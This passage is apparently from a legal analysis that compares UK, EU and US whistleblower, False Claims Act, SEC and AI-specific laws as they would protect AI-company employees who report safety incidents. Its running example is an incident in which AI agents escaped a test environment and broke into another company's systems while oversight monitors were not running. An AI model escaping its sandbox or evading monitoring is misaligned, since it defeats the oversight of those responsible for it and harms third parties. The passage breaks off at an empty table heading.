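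To be protected, British workers must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several listed wrongs, which include breaches of law and danger to anyone's health or safety. The disclosure must also convey information, which the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v. London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018) requires enough factual content and specificity to be capable of showing one of those wrongs. An employee who writes only that her company was "reckless" may fail this test, but she could pass it by citing specific events from the company's incident report.

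Under section 43G of the same act, an earlier disclosure can even help protect a worker who goes to outsiders such as journalists. One way to qualify is to have already given "substantially the same information" to the employer or an official regulator. The later disclosure can add what anyone did, or failed to do, in response to the earlier one. The worker must still meet further conditions, including that going outside was reasonable in the circumstances. The idea is that a worker who got no result from the responsible people has a better reason to try someone else.

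EU law appears less favorable. Directive 2019/1937 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Under recital 43, part of the explanatory preamble, protection should not extend to information "already fully available in the public domain", or to unsubstantiated rumors and hearsay. The recital's reason is that protection exists to prevent breaches, which requires people to supply the information necessary to reveal them.

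The word "fully" limits the exclusion considerably. If a company publishes the date and scale of an incident and an employee repeats both but adds that managers had refused a safeguard, her information is not fully available to the public. The exclusion also appears only in a recital in the directive's preamble, not in the operative articles that define information on breaches and set the conditions for protection. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. National judges may still use the recital to interpret the articles, and member states may give whistleblowers more protection than the directive requires, so the outcome could vary by country.

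The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has protected a whistleblower who added to an existing public debate. In 2012 French television broadcast a program on favorable tax arrangements in Luxembourg, based on documents that an employee of the accounting firm PwC had copied. Raphaël Halet, another PwC employee, then gave the same journalist 16 more documents, mostly multinational companies' tax returns. A Luxembourg court convicted and fined him, partly because it thought his documents added nothing essential or previously unknown to the debate. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the human rights court's Grand Chamber found by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It held that further information can still be in the public interest after a debate has begun, because debates develop and whistleblowers also aim to change the situation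 they report.

*Halet* concerned a criminal conviction rather than a dismissal, and the court balanced several factors, including the harm to PwC and the severity of the penalty. Halet had also supplied new documents, even if the general subject was familiar. The judgment is therefore good authority for an employee who adds detail to a published account, but weaker for one who adds nothing.

### Private fraud suits and the public disclosure bar

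Congress has been much stricter about private suits under the False Claims Act, which it tightened because of *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943). Electrical contractors in the Pittsburgh area had rigged bids on federally funded projects. They had already been prosecuted and had paid $54,000 in fines when Morris Marcus sued them under the act. The government said he had taken his allegations from the indictment, though he claimed to have done his own investigation.

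The Supreme Court let Marcus keep his $315,000 judgment, half of which would go to him. The act did not then require a plaintiff to contribute new information. The court added that even if Marcus had discovered nothing, his suit would bring the government about three times as much as the fines had. But other people could now copy an indictment into a civil complaint and claim half of the proceeds, which the government could have collected in full by bringing the suit itself.

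Congress responded within the year by barring any suit based on information that the government already had. This stopped the copying, but it also blocked people who had uncovered fraud themselves. In *United States ex rel. Wisconsin v. Dean* (1984), the state of Wisconsin had investigated fraud against Medicaid, a health program funded jointly by the states and the federal government, and reported it to federal officials as the law required. An appeals court held that Wisconsin could not sue, because its own report had given those officials the information.

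In 1986 Congress replaced that test with the public disclosure bar. The government's own knowledge no longer mattered. Courts had to dismiss a private suit based on allegations or transactions already made public through listed channels, including court hearings, government reports and the news media. Congress made an exception for an original source, which it defined at the time as someone who had "direct and independent knowledge" of the information and had voluntarily given it to the government before suing.

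*Rockwell International v. United States* (2007) shows how narrow the original-source exception could be. James Stone had been an engineer at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado that Rockwell ran for the government. He predicted that a system for mixing toxic sludge with cement would produce unstable blocks because of a fault in its piping. The blocks failed after he had left the plant, but according to the evidence at trial, the cause was a foreman using too little cement. The Supreme Court held that Stone was not an original source of the claims on which the jury had found for him, because he had predicted a failure but did not know about the one that happened. An AI developer's employee who warned about weak monitoring might have a similar problem if a later incident turned out to have another cause.

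Congress revised the bar again in 2010, making it more favorable to insiders. Only federal hearings and reports now count among the official channels, so a document that a company files with a state agency does not trigger the bar by itself. A court can no longer dismiss a suit under the bar if the Justice Department opposes dismissal. Congress also dropped the requirement that an original source have "direct" knowledge. A person can now qualify by having voluntarily told the government before the facts became public. Someone who comes forward later needs knowledge that is "independent of and materially adds to" what is public, and must give it to the government before suing.

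Courts have had to define "materially adds." In *Moore & Company v. Majestic Blue Fisheries* (2016), the Third Circuit appeals court allowed a suit by a law firm that had learned details of an alleged fraud while litigating another case. It held that a plaintiff can qualify by adding significantly to the essential facts about who did what, when, where and how. In *Winkelman v. CVS Caremark* (2016), the First Circuit rejected a suit over drug prices because the plaintiffs' details added little to extensive earlier disclosures. It observed that the more detail is already public, the harder it is to add something material. By that reasoning, OpenAI's employees would find it harder to add materially to the company's 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion than to the seven bullet points it published in July.

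An insider who gets past the bar may still receive a smaller award. If the government takes over a suit, the plaintiff normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds, but the court can award at most 10 percent if the case depends primarily on specific information from public hearings, reports or the news media that the plaintiff did not supply.

**Whether a company's own web page counts.** The statute does not list company statements among the channels of public disclosure, so a company that wants to rely on its own incident report has to argue that its website belongs to the "news media". In *Osheroff v. Humana* (2015), health clinics in Florida had advertised free transport, meals and other services to patients, which the plaintiff alleged were illegal inducements. The appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that the clinics' newspaper advertisements and public websites, which they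 had intended for a wide audience, were news media.

A federal district court in California took a narrower view in *Integra Med Analytics v. Providence Health* (2019). It thought the ordinary meaning of "news media" could not cover everything on the internet, and considered factors such as whether a site conveys newsworthy information and has some editorial independence from its sources. An appeals court later ended the case on other grounds. The California court's reading fits ordinary English better, since few people would call a company a news organization because it published a statement about itself. The Florida approach makes more sense if the rule's purpose is only to stop people from copying what anyone can find.

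For a well-known AI incident, the disagreement affects relatively few facts. Newspapers covered OpenAI's main admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion within a day, and those articles are news media under either approach. The status of the web page matters when a detail appears in a technical report but no journalist repeated it. An insider in Florida who relied on such a detail could face the bar, while one in California might not.

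The question arises only if someone has defrauded the federal government, for example by selling a system to a federal agency after lying about its safeguards. An escape from a test environment is not in itself a false claim for payment.

### The SEC's "original information"

The SEC's award program also requires new information. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, original information must come from the whistleblower's "independent knowledge or analysis", and the SEC must not already know it from another source, unless the whistleblower is the original source. It also must not come exclusively from allegations in hearings, government reports or the news media, unless the whistleblower was a source of the information.

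The SEC's rules define independent knowledge as factual information that a person did not obtain from publicly available sources. An engineer who watched a test go wrong has independent knowledge of it even after her company describes the test online. But if the SEC has already read the company's description, her account of the same facts is not new to the agency. If the company learned those facts from her, she can still count as their original source, even though the SEC first received them from the company.

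The SEC's rules also protect people who report inside the company first. If an employee uses an internal reporting procedure and takes the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats it as submitted on the date of her internal report. She keeps her priority even if the company publishes an incident report in the meantime. An employee who told no one until the company published has no earlier date to rely on.

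Whistleblowers can receive awards for independent analysis of public material. The SEC's rules define this as examining and evaluating information that may be publicly available, in a way that "reveals information that is not generally known or available to the public". In 2020 guidance, the SEC explained that the analysis must offer insight beyond what would be reasonably apparent to its own staff from the public material. The SEC announced one such award in January 2016, of more than $700,000, to a company outsider whose detailed analysis had led to a successful case.

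An insider could use this route with an incident report. Suppose a developer publishes the times at which its alarms went off, and has separately told investors that its staff answer every alarm within an hour. An engineer might be able to use her technical expertise to show from the published times that the alarms could not have worked as the company described. The SEC could treat her analysis as original information even though every figure in it was public. Just pointing out that the two statements conflict might not be enough, since SEC staff could notice that themselves. To earn an award, she would still need her information to lead to large enough sanctions for a securities violation.

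### Why a bar on copied suits does not settle the question of dismissal

The award rules exist to protect the money that awards are paid from. Under the False Claims Act, a private plaintiff's award comes out of a recovery that would otherwise go to the government. If the plaintiff copied the case from an indictment, the government has paid for information it already had. Congress set up the SEC's award fund with penalties from wrongdoers, and paying for facts the agency already has would do little to bring in more penalties.

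The reason for denying a reward to someone who copies a public document is that paying her would take money from the government or from another whistleblower. That reason does not apply to protection from dismissal, because an employee who repeats a known fact and keeps her job takes nothing from either.

American law separates rewards for whistleblowers from protection against retaliation, sometimes within a single statute. Dodd-Frank requires original information for an award, but not for protection from retaliation. Under the SEC's rules, an employee who reports a possible violation to the agency in writing need not qualify for an award to be protected. The False Claims Act also forbids retaliation against employees who take lawful steps to stop fraud on the government. In *McKenzie v. BellSouth* (1997), the Sixth Circuit appeals court dismissed an employee's fraud suit because its allegations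 were already public, but considered her retaliation claim separately. It rejected that claim because her complaints had not alerted the company to a possible fraud case, not because the facts were public.

Employees also have to decide whether to speak before they know what the recipient already knows. Someone planning to sue for a share of millions of dollars can hire a lawyer to search the public record, but an engineer deciding whether to email a regulator cannot reasonably be expected to check each sentence against the company's posts, corrections and technical appendices. If she lost her protection whenever one of those documents already contained a fact she reported, she would have a strong reason to say nothing, even about facts the company had left out.

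A newness requirement in retaliation law would also give employers some control over who is protected. A company could publish a brief admission and then argue that anyone who spoke about the incident was merely repeating the admission. In fraud suits, the original-source exception limits this problem by allowing an insider who materially adds to the public account to proceed, but *Meuwissen* had no equivalent exception.

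There is a serious argument for protecting only disclosures of new information. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could copy a paragraph from her company's incident report into an email to a regulator, then claim that any dismissal was retaliation. Courts worried about this tactic in the federal cases, and the lawyer whom the California court appointed to argue against the bartender's side in *Kolla's* raised it again. But an employee can use the same tactic with new information, so a newness requirement is a poor way to detect it. It is better to ask why the employer acted. A company that recorded the employee's poor work before she sent the email has a good defense, though proving it may require expensive litigation.

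### One engineer's report under each law

Suppose an engineer runs safety tests at an AI developer. The company's incident report, which newspapers have covered, says that some tests ran without monitoring, although the company had promised customers that it monitored all of them. She writes to the appropriate public authority to report this. In one version, she only repeats the published facts and says that they show a breach of the law. In the other, she adds that she had asked her manager in writing for monitoring and that he refused because of a launch date. The table assumes that each law covers her employer and the wrong she alleges, and that her belief is reasonable.

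| Law | She repeats the published facts | She adds the manager's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| US civil service law after *Meuwissen* and before the 2012 act | No protection, because the facts are public | Protection for the part about the refusal |
| US civil service law since the 2012 act | Protection | Protection |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5(b) | Protection if the authority already knew the facts, and very probably if it did not | Protection |
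| UK Employment Rights Act | Protection, if she reasonably believes she is acting in the public interest | Protection on the same condition |
| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Doubtful, because recital 43 excludes fully public information but no article does | Protection, because the information is not fully public |
| False Claims Act, private suit | The court must dismiss it unless the government objects or she told the government before the facts became public | The suit can proceed if the refusal materially adds to the public facts and she told the government before suing |
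| False Claims Act, retaliation | Public facts do not defeat her claim, but she must show that she was trying to stop fraud on the government | The same |
| SEC award | None, unless the company's facts came from her or her analysis reveals something not generally known | Possible, if the refusal is new to the SEC and leads to sanctions of more than $1 million |
| Dodd-Frank Act, retaliation | Protection, if she wrote to the SEC before the company retaliated | The same |

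## What AI laws and bills protect, and whom

Legislators have tried in different ways to protect AI employees who report a danger that no law forbids. The two main American texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025), which is still a bill. Employees in New York and Illinois can use general employment statutes that cover reports of dangers as well as violations. The European Union has extended its Whistleblower Directive to breaches of its AI Act.

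An invented case helps to compare these laws and bills. Suppose an engineer who runs cyber tests at OpenAI emailed her director in April 2026 that the company was testing its strongest models without monitoring. He replied that the release schedule left no time to change this. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face intrusion lists early signals from late May onward but not her email. In December she sends the email to a public authority and says that the report is misleading without it. Her story resembles what two employees told The New York Times, except that she goes to an authority instead of a newspaper.

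| Law | People covered | Recipients | Belief required | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues with power to investigate | Reasonable cause | Court orders and attorney's fees, on top of other state remedies |
| S. 1792 (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues with power to act | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
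| New York Labor Law, section 740 (in force) | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Supervisors and public bodies, including legislatures and agencies | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act (in force) | Employees | Supervisors, company officers, government agencies | Good-faith belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, a civil penalty |
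| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive (in force) | Workers, contractors, shareholders, former staff, job applicants | Company channels, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, the public under conditions | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Set by national law |

None of the four American texts excludes facts that are already public from its protection. In SB 53, the words "publicly accessible" concern what a model tells its users. If a model gives out information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, the resulting danger does not count as a catastrophic risk. S. 1792 would also avoid the old dispute over the meaning of "disclose", because it would protect employees for "providing information".

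### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section protects only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of an incident response team fits this definition. Someone who maintains the company's servers probably does not, even if she is the first to notice that an agent has escaped. The engineer in the example has a good argument that testing models for dangerous cyber skills is a way of assessing risk, but the statute does not define "responsible".

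Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the danger when they compare SB 53 with the federal bill, so they make SB 53 look narrower than it is.

The threshold for danger is high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face agents arguably met the conditions on conduct, but nothing published about the intrusion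 suggests damage on that scale. The engineer could argue that the statute concerns risk and that a stronger model might do far more harm next time, but an email about missing monitors is weak evidence of a risk that large.

Her better route is to report a violation of SB 53, which forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. If a statement in the published incident report misled readers about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, OpenAI broke the law by publishing it, and a covered employee who tells the attorney general so makes a protected disclosure. She does not need to show that the intrusion came close to a catastrophe, and she is protected even if she is wrong about the violation, as long as she has reasonable cause for her belief.

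OpenAI could answer that it was describing a security breach and not catastrophic risk, though that is harder to argue about an autonomous cyberattack than about a stolen laptop. It could also argue that an omission is not a statement. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for securities law in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that a company's complete silence on a subject does not violate the SEC's rule against misleading statements, but that a statement can if it withholds what readers need to understand it. California's courts are free to read SB 53 differently, but they may well find the distinction useful.

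Under that distinction, the engineer's case depends on what OpenAI wrote in the rest of its report. OpenAI did not claim that nobody raised concerns about monitoring before May, which her email would have directly contradicted, and it admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors had not run on these tests. She would have to argue that leaving her email out of the list of early signals leads readers to think staff failed to notice a problem, when in fact a director had decided to accept it. That argument is reasonable, and she needs only reasonable cause to be protected. The attorney general would need more to win a penalty, because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the people who wrote the August report may never have seen her April email.

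The engineer may also have a simpler claim. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's response to critical safety incidents and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. If OpenAI's framework required monitoring that the April tests lacked, she could report that breach whatever the August report contained. Only the attorney general can sue over such violations, for up to $1 million each.

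California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The Hugging Face intrusion may not qualify as a critical safety incident. Most of the definition covers only incidents that cause death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke this. The July tests measured skill at hacking other software, so that exception might not apply to OpenAI, but someone would still have to prove the deception and the increased risk.

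If the intrusion did qualify, an insider's evidence of what staff knew could show that the 15 days began earlier than the company thought. A message from 10 July might show this, but the engineer's email from April could not, because it was sent before the intrusion and so cannot show when anyone discovered it.

The attorney general is the safest recipient for an employee's report. SB 53 lists him first among the permitted recipients, and the Los Angeles Times reported that when his office sued OpenAI in November, it invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. The Office of Emergency Services must accept incident reports from the public, but SB 53's whistleblower section does not list it as a recipient. An employee who reported only to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law.

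It is also unclear whether SB 53 protects reports to Congress, because the law refers to "a federal authority" without defining it. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee examining the breach, wrote to OpenAI in September that it had "redacted many important details". He asked for records of how the company handled rogue AI activity, and the engineer's email might well be one. Section 1102.5 is again a fallback, since it also covers reports of violations to a public body conducting an inquiry.

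The same general law partly makes up for SB 53's narrow definition of covered employees. SB 53 states that employees outside that definition keep their right to report violations of its rules under section 1102.5. A server engineer who reasonably believes that the August report was illegally misleading can therefore also tell the attorney general. But SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, and it gives her no right to use the anonymous channel it creates.

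The act requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must send the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the act but sees a step forward in its protection of internal reporting and its requirement that companies inform employees of their rights. Anonymity would do little to protect the engineer in the example, because a complaint about an email that one person sent to one director identifies the sender.

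If OpenAI dismissed her, she would have to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company would then have to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can issue a temporary order in her favor while the case continues, and when deciding whether to, it must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise be afraid to speak. But the public might never read what she reported, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The attorney general's annual summaries of them, which begin in 2027, must be anonymized.

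### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 1792 in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* records a House version introduced the same day. The bill would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

The bill defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could allow someone to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. This would cover an employee who reports that a foreign government could copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion poorly, because the danger there was what OpenAI's models did to another company, not that someone might acquire them.

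The definition of an AI violation is much broader. It includes any breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI. It also includes a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if no statute forbids the danger.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit considered the dismissal of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who had told The Washington Post that her force was short of officers. The court said that judges should consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. The test does not require a catastrophe, and Sayidali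 and colleagues are right that the standard is much easier to meet than SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries.

It could still exclude some of the warnings that AI researchers most want to give. If an employee warns that models of the next decade may escape human control, a court might call the danger speculative because it is distant, however serious it is. The employee would have something specific to point to after seeing an agent reach the internet from a supposedly closed environment.

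Another difficulty is that S. 1792 protects information about a *failure to respond* to a danger, rather than about the danger itself. The bill's supporters tend to overlook this, and Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting employees who disclose a danger. An engineer who is the first to notice a danger may have no such failure to report, because nobody has had a chance to respond yet. A court might read the bill broadly enough to protect her, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the danger itself to the definition.

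The engineer with the April email does not have this problem. She warned her director, he declined to act, and in July agents broke into another company. If S. 1792 were law, she could report his refusal as a failure to respond. She would still have to defend her belief that the danger was to public safety or national security, which a court might doubt if the damage was confined to a few companies' systems. What OpenAI left out of its August report would matter less under the bill than under California law, because the omission would not by itself be an AI violation unless it broke a federal law, such as the ban on deceptive business practices.

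The bill's remedies are strong on paper. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. Legal 500 gives the time limit as six years, but that applies to the court case. The complaint has to come first, and the bill borrows the procedure for it from an aviation safety statute that allows only 90 days. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could lose her claim.

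### The federal bills in December 2026

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee responsible for labor. Twenty-two groups addressed a letter supporting the bill to the committee's chairman, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so sponsors often attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them when Grassley introduced it.

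In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. Any single senator can block a bill under this procedure (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, on a different AI measure). Grassley's bill already had poor prospects. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably for the rest of the year.

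S. 1792 had not become law by the start of December, and the fate of the amendment was also undecided. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing on 1 December to add chip export rules to the final defense bill. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Grassley's supporters would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

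The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to federal regulators and accept outside audits twice a year. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues report that the draft also includes whistleblower protections, but they consider S. 1792 the stronger proposal.

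Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills, and the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act would create duties for companies that train frontier models, including incident reports and review by independent organizations. These duties would not by themselves protect an employee who reveals that the company has neglected them, but S. 1792 would, because a breach of the FRONTIER Act would be a breach of federal law related to AI.

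If Congress passed only the safety rules, some employees could end up worse off. The June draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that these include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might then no longer apply. If so, California's general whistleblower law would remain, but the engineer could no longer cite the ban as the law OpenAI had broken. By November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Whether the ban survived would then depend on what the federal law said about misleading statements.

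### New York and Illinois

Since 2022, New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, has protected employees who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. They can skip this step in some circumstances, for example if they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

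If the engineer worked in OpenAI's New York office, she would have met this condition in April by emailing her director. Section 740 would then protect her report that the tests were dangerous if a court accepted that unmonitored hacking tests endanger public safety. She could not rely on a danger to national security, which the statute does not mention. Her complaint about the August report is weaker because a misleading report is not obviously a danger to health or safety, so she would have to identify a law that it broke.

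The state's new AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so OpenAI cannot have broken it in August 2026. The act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees who report breaches of it will depend on section 740 for protection.

Illinois, like New York, protects more than reports of illegal conduct, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered reports of a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It requires only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than a reasonable belief. If the engineer worked remotely from Chicago and reported to a government agency, her warning would have about the same protection as in New York, and she would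 not have to tell a supervisor first.

In 2026 Illinois also passed SB 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. The audits could make employees' warnings more credible, since an auditor might find the same missing monitors, but the engineer can rely on the Whistleblower Act whatever the auditors find.

### The European Union

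Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can write to it anonymously, in any official EU language. Those who report to it get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

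The directive protects reports of actual or potential breaches and of attempts to conceal them. It does not protect a warning about a danger that involves no breach of EU law in the fields it covers. The engineer therefore needs to identify a legal duty that OpenAI may have breached. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to keep them secure and to report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code gives a company five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

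These reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. An omission from a report on OpenAI's website is therefore not in itself a breach of the AI Act, which makes the engineer's position quite different from her position in California. If OpenAI's account to the AI Office also left out her warning, she could better argue that the company had failed to report properly or had tried to conceal a breach. She might not know what OpenAI had told the AI Office, but the directive requires only reasonable grounds for her belief. Recital 43, which would deny protection for fully public information, should not affect her because nobody has published the email.

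The AI Act also may not have covered the tests. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage in July. If the breach concerned only that model and not the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, what the engineer reported might fall outside the act. Her protection would then depend on whether she had reasonable grounds to believe the act applied.

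The directive also protects some people who go to the press. None of the American laws compared here does this for employees of private companies. An employee could qualify if an authority took no appropriate action on her report within the time allowed, normally three months, or if she had reasonable grounds to think there was an imminent danger to the public. Her protection depends on where she works. She could rely on the Irish law implementing the directive if she worked in Dublin. In San Francisco she could still write to the AI Office, but if OpenAI dismissed her for it, she would probably have to seek a remedy under American law.

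## What employees may say once a report is published

The laws compared so far mostly protect reports to authorities. An employee who wants to discuss a published incident with a journalist, an external evaluator or the public must first consider the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined. A company that publishes an incident report usually gives up secrecy only for the facts in it. The employee can normally repeat those facts, but she may breach her contract if she corrects the report with a detail the company left out.

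### Which facts stop being secret

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the right to it. Confidentiality agreements usually cover much more, including internal emails and decisions with no value to competitors. They typically make an exception for public information, unless the employee made it public by breaking the agreement.

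A company can publish a general fact and keep the details secret. *Altavion v. Konica Minolta* (2014) concerned a barcode that a small company had invented to detect changes to printed documents. A California appeals court held that the general idea was not a trade secret, because the company had shared it with others, but that its more specific design concepts could be. By the same reasoning, a developer can admit that its monitors failed and still treat how they work as a trade secret.

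Suppose a developer writes in its incident report, "Our staff stopped the test within an hour of the first alert." An engineer who worked on the test might reply in three ways.

- **"They took an hour to stop it, which was far too long."** She repeats a published fact and adds an opinion. Her confidentiality agreement does not prevent this, although a non-disparagement clause might.
- **"That isn't what happened."** She gives no detail, but she implies that unpublished records contradict the company. The company could hardly call this a trade secret, since no competitor could use it. It might still claim a breach of contract, because she is drawing on what she learned at work.
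- **"The first alert came two days earlier, from a tool that looks for encoded text in outgoing traffic, and the duty manager dismissed it."** This tells readers the most and is the likeliest to breach her contract. The tool's method may be a trade secret, and a description of it could help an attacker. The date and the manager's decision have little commercial value, but a typical agreement covers them too.

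She could correct the report without mentioning the tool. That would make a trade secret suit much less likely, but the company could still sue her for breaking the agreement.

English courts have given some help to employees who correct a misleading public statement. In *Initial Services v. Putterill* (1967), a laundry company's former sales manager had given company documents to the *Daily Mail*. He said they showed price-fixing and that the company had misled customers about why it had raised prices. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out his defense that the disclosure was in the public interest. In *Campbell v. MGN* (2004), a celebrity privacy case, the House of Lords made a distinction that could also apply to employees. The model Naomi Campbell had falsely denied taking drugs, and she conceded that a newspaper could therefore report her addiction. By three votes to two, the judges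 held that it should not have published the details of her treatment.

American law has no general defense of this kind. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that would conceal wrongdoing, but they consider how much material the employee took and why. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee preparing a fraud suit copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. A federal appeals court upheld the company's contract claim against her because she had not justified taking so much.

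### Legal limits on company secrecy

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so an employee has to rely on statutes and regulations that override her contract. Most of these laws cover only reports to the government.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), gives employees immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidential reports to officials and lawyers. It also lets an employee who sues for retaliation use the secret in court if she files it under seal. But the statute does not mention breach of contract, and the employee may have to prove that she qualifies for immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts declined to dismiss an insurer's suit against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish the immunity.

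California's general whistleblower statute does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets (Labor Code section 1102.5(g)). An engineer who sent the attorney general a secret design document might therefore be immune from a trade secret suit but still have trouble challenging her dismissal under that statute.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, and it expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which the warning had stopped someone from talking to it. The agency has also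 applied the rule to privately held companies, so an AI developer does not have to be publicly traded to be covered. The rule does not cover conversations with reporters or evaluators.

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act can protect employees who speak to the press. It covers employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this includes appeals to people outside the company. The subject must relate to the employees' own interests at work, which is a serious obstacle for anyone worried mainly about the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their concern was for the patients, not their own working conditions.

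The National Labor Relations Act may not protect an AI employee who warns that escaped agents could harm the public. She has a better case if she and her colleagues say that release schedules force them to skip checks, or that managers punish staff for talking to evaluators. The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and it does not give anyone a right to publish trade secrets. Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code also forbids employers to punish staff for disclosing working conditions, with an exception for trade secrets and proprietary information.

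| Rule | Regulators | External evaluators | Press |
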